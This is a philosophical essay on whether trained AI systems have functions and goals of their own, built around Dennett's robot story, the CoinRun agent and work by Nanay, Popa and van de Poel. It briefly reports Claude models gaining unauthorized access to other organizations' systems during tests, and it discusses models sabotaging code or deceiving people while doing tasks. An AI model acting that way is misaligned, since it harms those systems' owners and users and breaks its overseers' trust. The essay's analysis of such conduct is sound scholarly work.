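Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four earlier tests in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, although they did. The report attributes the open connection to a "misconfiguration", a word for a mistake in setting up equipment, but says the models "gained unauthorized access" to other organizations' systems, a phrase people also use for human intruders.

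Describing a model's conduct as "sabotage" is more informative than calling it a "malfunction," which would apply equally to a crash. "Sabotage" means that the model damaged work it was supposed to help with. It also suggests where else the problem might occur, since a model that sabotages code during a test might do the same to a customer's code. However, the word seems to imply that a model can intend damage, which depends on whether it has goals of its own.

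The engineering vocabulary doesn't require that assumption. If developers want an assistant to be honest in the way that people want a dishwasher to be quiet, honesty is a constraint on how it does its job. An assistant that completes a task by deceiving someone is then misfunctioning in Floridi and colleagues' sense, if the deception is typical of the model and avoidable. This description directs attention to the makers because it compares the model with what they were supposed to build. People who read only that a model sabotaged some code may blame the model, as they would blame a disloyal employee, and forget to ask how its developers trained it.

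## Whether an artifact can have a function and goals of its own

Calling a model's conduct sabotage attributes a goal to the model, and having a goal is different from having a function. A function sets a standard by which people judge a thing, while a goal guides the thing's own behavior. A kettle has only a function, and a wolf has only goals, such as catching a deer. A guide dog has both. People gave it the function of leading a blind person safely through the streets, but the dog also wants food, company and squirrels to chase. If it drags its owner across a road after a squirrel, it fails at its function while pursuing a goal of its own.

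The derivation claim is only about what artifacts are for, so it could be true of a machine that, like the guide dog, had a function that people gave it and goals that they didn't. Some philosophers doubt that such a machine is possible, because they think any goal it pursued would belong to its makers. Others think a machine could have purposes as real as ours.

### Predicting from a function and from a goal

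Daniel Dennett's theory of "stances" offers a practical way to tell a function from a goal. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) explains the stances as three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing's parts have functions and perform them, and so can predict how a radio will behave from knowing what each part is for. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever furthers those goals. People can choose whichever stance gives accurate predictions with the least effort.

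If a radio doesn't behave as the design stance predicts, its owner switches to the physical stance and looks for a loose wire. Someone who knows that the CoinRun agent is for collecting coins will wrongly expect it to go for the coin. Switching to the physical stance and inspecting its internal values won't easily improve the prediction, but treating it as an agent that wants to go right will. The agent's function and its apparent goal therefore support different predictions.

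Vermaas and colleagues find that Dennett describes the design stance in two ways. Sometimes he says that designers' intentions are irrelevant to function, as when someone buys an old iron as a doorstop or uses a mainframe computer to anchor a boat. At other times he seems to rely on those intentions, as when he predicts a chess computer's moves from knowledge of how people designed it. Vermaas and colleagues propose recognizing two design stances, only one of which assumes a designer with goals and beliefs.

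Applying the design stance to trained systems without reference to a designer is risky. If a system's function is whichever one gives accurate predictions, then the CoinRun agent's function is to go right, and it doesn't fail when it misses the coin. Its function and its goal are then the same, and the player has no reason to complain.

### Dogs and grapevines

Domesticated plants and animals show that human and non-human purposes can coexist in one thing. Sperber calls them biological artifacts and argues that they have both cultural and biological functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his seedless grapes still have the biological function of attracting eaters who spread the plant, but the eaters are now people, who grow new vines from parts of old ones. The grapes serve both the grower and the vine by being good to eat.

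Sperber's point is about two kinds of function, but something similar is true of a guide dog's function and its goals. A trainer who rewards the dog with food for stopping at the curb uses the dog's own goals to get it to do what people want. The dog's goals conflict with its function only in situations like the one with the squirrel.

Trained systems differ from dogs, which had goals before people used them. Wolves hunted long before anyone kept a dog, and a puppy wants food before it meets a trainer. Breeders and trainers have since changed what dogs want. A neural network starts with random parameters and pursues nothing, so any goal it ends up with comes from a process that people set up for their own reasons.

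A trained system's goals can come from humans without being human goals. Retrievers are eager to fetch because breeders favored dogs that fetched game. If a retriever brings its owner a neighbor's shoe, breeding explains why it wanted to fetch something, but neither the breeder nor the owner wanted the shoe.

A dog may also have goals in a fuller sense than any current machine. *Desire homuncularism*, an essay on agency and ethical standing, suggests that systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and perhaps today's language models, don't "really care" about their goals. A system that doesn't care about its goals seems more like a tool, and would be easier to shut down safely because it is less likely to fight for them. If this is right, the difference matters for safety and for how people ought to treat machines. But it doesn't settle whether human purposes determine a machine's goals,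 since a system could be indifferent to a goal that nobody gave it.

### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett's best-known argument on this subject is a story about a robot. An early version appeared in the chapter *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* of a 1987 book, and he retold it in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to spend about four hundred years in a freezing chamber. The chamber needs energy and protection throughout, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. Even in a well-chosen fixed place, it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a freeway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the chamber.

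In Dennett's thought experiment, a robot must keep you alive while you sleep until 2401. Because you will be unconscious, it has to make its own plans for finding energy, recognizing danger and dealing with other sleepers' robots, some of which may try to exploit it. It will work out secondary goals from its main goal. Some of these may lead to century-long projects, and some may be mistakes. Another robot might even persuade yours to give up its mission and serve a different one. Your robot would still be an artifact, but in Dennett's words it would be following aims "partly of its own devising".

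The story is about *intentionality*, the property that thoughts and words have of being about something. A shopping list means milk and eggs only because someone uses it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Many philosophers, including John Searle, think that computers also have only derived intentionality, while human minds have original intentionality. This view implies that you are the source of all the robot's purposes, however far it strays. Dennett calls this "client centrism".

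Dennett then applies the same reasoning to people. Natural selection shaped human bodies as "survival machines" that preserve genes until the genes can copy themselves. If the robot's purposes are only derived from yours, then your purposes are only derived from those of your genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed this comparison as too radical, since he thought the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

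The reader can either accept that nobody has original purposes or concede that a sufficiently complex artifact can have real ones. Dennett recommends the second option. He thinks that genes are the original source of human purposes, but that experience and culture have let people develop purposes almost independent of them, and that a robot could do the same.

The CoinRun agent is far simpler than Dennett's robot, with no projects and no need to protect itself, which makes it a worse example of an artifact with its own goals. But it is a better example in one respect, because nobody can trace its goal back to one that its makers succeeded in giving it. The robot starts with its owner's goal and drifts away from it, whereas the agent never had the goal its makers intended.

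The story doesn't count against the derivation claim about function. The robot has changed its goals, but its function is still to protect its owner. If she woke up in 2401 in a failing chamber because the robot had gone off to serve someone else, she could rightly say that it had failed to do what it was for.

### Why derived purposes may still differ

Fred Dretske objected to Dennett that an artifact could acquire original intentionality but couldn't have it when it was created. Dennett replies that Dretske is looking for a sharp boundary where there is only gradual change. He also finds it odd to count a machine's own experience but not the earlier experience its engineers drew on, if both would produce the same structure. In his view, a system's ability to respond flexibly to new situations matters most, and its history of doing so is only evidence of that ability.

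Dretske's distinction is hard to apply to a trained network, because training comes before release but already consists of acting and receiving feedback. Butlin's account, which draws on Dretske's work, implies that the CoinRun agent has goals because it was trained this way. Dennett's test gives weaker support for attributing goals to the agent, because it adjusts to new obstacles but not to a coin in a new place.

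In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (2006), Bence Nanay argues that Dennett's comparison between people and artifacts rests on a mistake about natural selection. If someone designs a corkscrew to open wine bottles, that is enough to explain why it has the function of opening them. A mass-produced corkscrew has this function because somebody designed its type. The design doesn't fully explain why a corkscrew actually opens any bottles, because someone also has to know how to use it.

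Natural selection didn't design your heart in this way. It favored the hearts of your ancestors, so it can explain your heart's function only if your heart belongs to the same type as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to decide whether it does:

- **Function.** Hearts might be whatever has the function of pumping blood. But function is what the explanation was supposed to explain, so this is circular.
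- **Form.** Hearts might share a certain shape and structure. But a fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- **Descent.** Hearts might be organs that come from copies of the same genes. But an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg also have a common origin, and one is a wing and the other a leg.

One could classify traits by *recent* common descent only, but Nanay argues that this reintroduces function. An eagle's eyes are the same type of trait as the ancient amphibian's eyes, but its wings are not the same type as the amphibian's forelegs. The only relevant difference is that natural selection kept favoring eyes for seeing but began to favor forelimbs for something new. So Nanay concludes that a computer's purposes are derived in a sense that ours are not.

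A selection theorist could answer that the last step isn't circular, because it derives a limb's function from what earlier limbs did that led to their being kept, which is a fact about the past. If that's right, Nanay's argument shows that biological functions need a longer explanation than a corkscrew's function does, but not a different kind of explanation.

A simpler difference seems more convincing, namely that a programmer has a plan before the program exists, while natural selection has none. Nanay grants this but doesn't think it alone defeats Dennett. It still matters for function, because the robot's owner wanted something from it and can be disappointed. Genes want nothing, so a person who decides not to have children isn't failing to carry out a plan they had for her.

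This difference explains why the robot has a function that can conflict with its goals. It doesn't show that those goals are less real than ours, and Nanay says his argument doesn't rule out thinking computers. His point about the corkscrew also supports separating the two questions. A games company's decision to build a coin-collecting agent can explain why the agent is for collecting coins, but not why it runs past them.

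### Whose goals does an AI system pursue?

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that an AI system's overall goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved the system. She allows that such a system can be an agent in a minimal sense, because it is distinct from its surroundings and acts by itself according to a goal or norm. She also allows that it can learn and set sub-goals that nobody specified.

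One of Popa's examples is software that monitors people's mental health. When the information is unclear, it overestimates the risk that a user will harm herself and advises her to get help. The designers' wish that people seek help explains this caution, which a description of how the program works cannot do. Popa contrasts such systems with animals, whose goals are survival and reproduction. Even if scientists created artificial organisms that reproduced, she thinks the research project would explain why they did so. For example, the scientists might have found reproduction cheaper than making every generation themselves.

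Popa's main concern is moral responsibility. Some philosophers think a machine that learns for itself creates a "responsibility gap", because nobody fully controls what it does. She thinks the gap appears only if we leave out the human goals that the machine serves. If a Mars rover learns its own way of exploring and falls into a hole, it has failed to do what its designers wanted, and they would probably take responsibility. If a robot toy learns to run around the apartment and injures a child, the toy may have been entertaining, but it broke a safety norm that its designers should have considered.

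These examples support Popa's claim about responsibility better than her claim about goals. Going right is not one of the agent's sub-goals in levels where the coin is elsewhere, because it doesn't help the agent get the coin. If every goal a machine pursues belongs to some person, it is hard to say who wanted the agent to go right. Popa could say that the agent has no goal in those levels and fails, but "it goes right" predicts its behavior there very well. Responsibility also doesn't require her claim about goals, since a dog's owner may be responsible for a bite without having wanted the dog to bite anyone.

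Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, agrees that human goals matter but puts AI systems in a category of their own. He treats them as *sociotechnical systems*, which combine technology, people and social rules. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023), he refers to his 2020 proposal that AI systems also contain artificial agents and the technical rules that regulate them. Unlike a traditional artifact such as a bridge, artificial agents respond to their surroundings and can change their own behavior without human interference.

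An artificial agent in this sense isn't a person. According to Popa, van de Poel thinks that such agents can *embody* values but cannot *embed* them in other things, because they lack intentionality. The term "artificial agent" describes how a thing comes to behave as it does, so an artificial agent can still have a function that people gave it. For example, a program that takes over a human operator's job still has the function of doing that job.

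### Dikes, bread knives and lost values

Van de Poel's idea of an embodied value comes from earlier work with Kroes. On their definition, an artifact *x* embodies a value *V* if its designed properties have the potential to achieve or contribute to *V*, under appropriate circumstances, *because* people designed *x* for *V*. The fact that people designed the artifact for the value must therefore explain its potential to serve that value.

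A sea dike embodies safety, because engineers design dikes to protect people from floods, and dikes do protect them. A bread knife can kill someone, but it doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A pacemaker made useless by bad design doesn't embody human well-being, even though its designers had well-being in mind. A value in this sense is different from a function, since the dike's function is to hold back water, and safety is the good that this does.

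The definition has a less comfortable result when harm is regular but unintended. Suppose a news recommender reliably leaves its users with a one-sided view of the world. Nobody designed it to mislead them, so by this definition it doesn't embody untruth. Van de Poel would say that its designers acquire a duty to redesign it, and that it fails to embody a good value rather than embodying a bad one. Heyndels (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Technology and Neutrality* that harmful functions can make a technology morally loaded even if nobody intended them. His view fits the ordinary complaint about such programs better, but makes it harder to explain why the bread knife isn't morally loaded too.

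Van de Poel says that an AI system "disembodies" a value if it originally embodied that value but then adapts so that it no longer serves it under normal circumstances. Suppose a company designs a customer-service program to be polite and lets it keep learning from conversations. If the program picks up insults from angry customers, it may stop embodying politeness while still performing its function of answering questions.

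Van de Poel doesn't think building moral reasoning into the system is a good solution. Nobody fully understands what human moral abilities consist of, and he thinks complex systems for controlling their surroundings can produce more unintended effects. He would rather have people monitor how a system changes and be able to reverse the changes, for instance by storing earlier versions.

This advice suits the customer-service program, but it wouldn't help with the CoinRun agent. Disembodiment describes a system that drifts away from its makers' values, like Dennett's robot. The CoinRun agent didn't change after training, so it didn't disembody anything. Its goal was wrong from the start, as misgeneralized goals are, so going back to a stored copy would make no difference.

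### Artifacts with no inner principle

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* suggests that people shouldn't be surprised when a system departs from its makers' ends, because nothing within an artifact holds it to them. Aristotle held that natural things have an inner source of change and stability. An acorn grows into an oak because of what it is, and a horse's nature prevents it from becoming a cow. Artifacts have no such source. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. The bed's end, to be slept on, comes from its maker and users.

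An AI system can also have several ends at once. Its training objective may differ from the purpose for which a company releases it, and both may differ from what a user wants. The account explains unplanned behavior in two ways. Some of it, such as acquiring resources, is a necessary means to one of these ends. The rest is accidental, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. On this account, both kinds are normal in complex artifacts and should be managed, for example by limiting how far ahead a system plans, rather than treated as software bugs to remove.

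The comparison with beds is a useful reminder that even a kettle has no standard of its own that requires it to boil water. But the comparison explains unwanted means better than unwanted goals. Going right isn't a necessary means of reaching a coin that lies elsewhere, and it is hardly an accident like the meeting at the market, because training consistently produced this behavior.

The contrast between artifacts and natural things is also less sharp for trained systems than for beds. A bed that someone knocks over stays where it falls, while the CoinRun agent dodges a monster and then resumes its course. This is a little like having an inner source of activity, though it doesn't ensure that the agent pursues its maker's goals.

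### Function, structure and aims

These positions differ in how far they would extend the derivation claim beyond function, to an artifact's structure or to everything it aims at.

| Position | Do human purposes settle its function? | Do they explain its structure? | Do they settle its aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes, but not only the designer's | Only at first, if it can go on changing itself | Only at first, if it is complex enough |
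| Nanay | Yes, the design is enough | He doesn't discuss this | He leaves this open |
| Popa | Yes | Partly, because it also learns | Yes, apart from the choice of sub-goals |
| Van de Poel | Yes | Only at first, because it adapts | It has no intentions, but it can stop serving its designers' values |
| *An Aristotelian ontology* | Yes | Partly, because the materials have natures of their own | They settle its ends but not every means or accident |

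All five accept the claim about function, or at least don't contradict it. None of them depends on a strict version of the claim about structure, which isn't strictly true even of a blacksmith's hammer.

The disagreement is about aims. If an effective objective counts as an aim, the CoinRun agent is a counterexample to the claim that human purposes settle every aim. A defender could claim only that human choices *caused* the agent to go right, but breeders' choices also caused the retriever to bring home the shoe. Popa could instead say that we should judge an AI system by human goals, whatever it pursues. That is more plausible, but it is the ordinary derivation claim about function rather than a claim about the system's aims.
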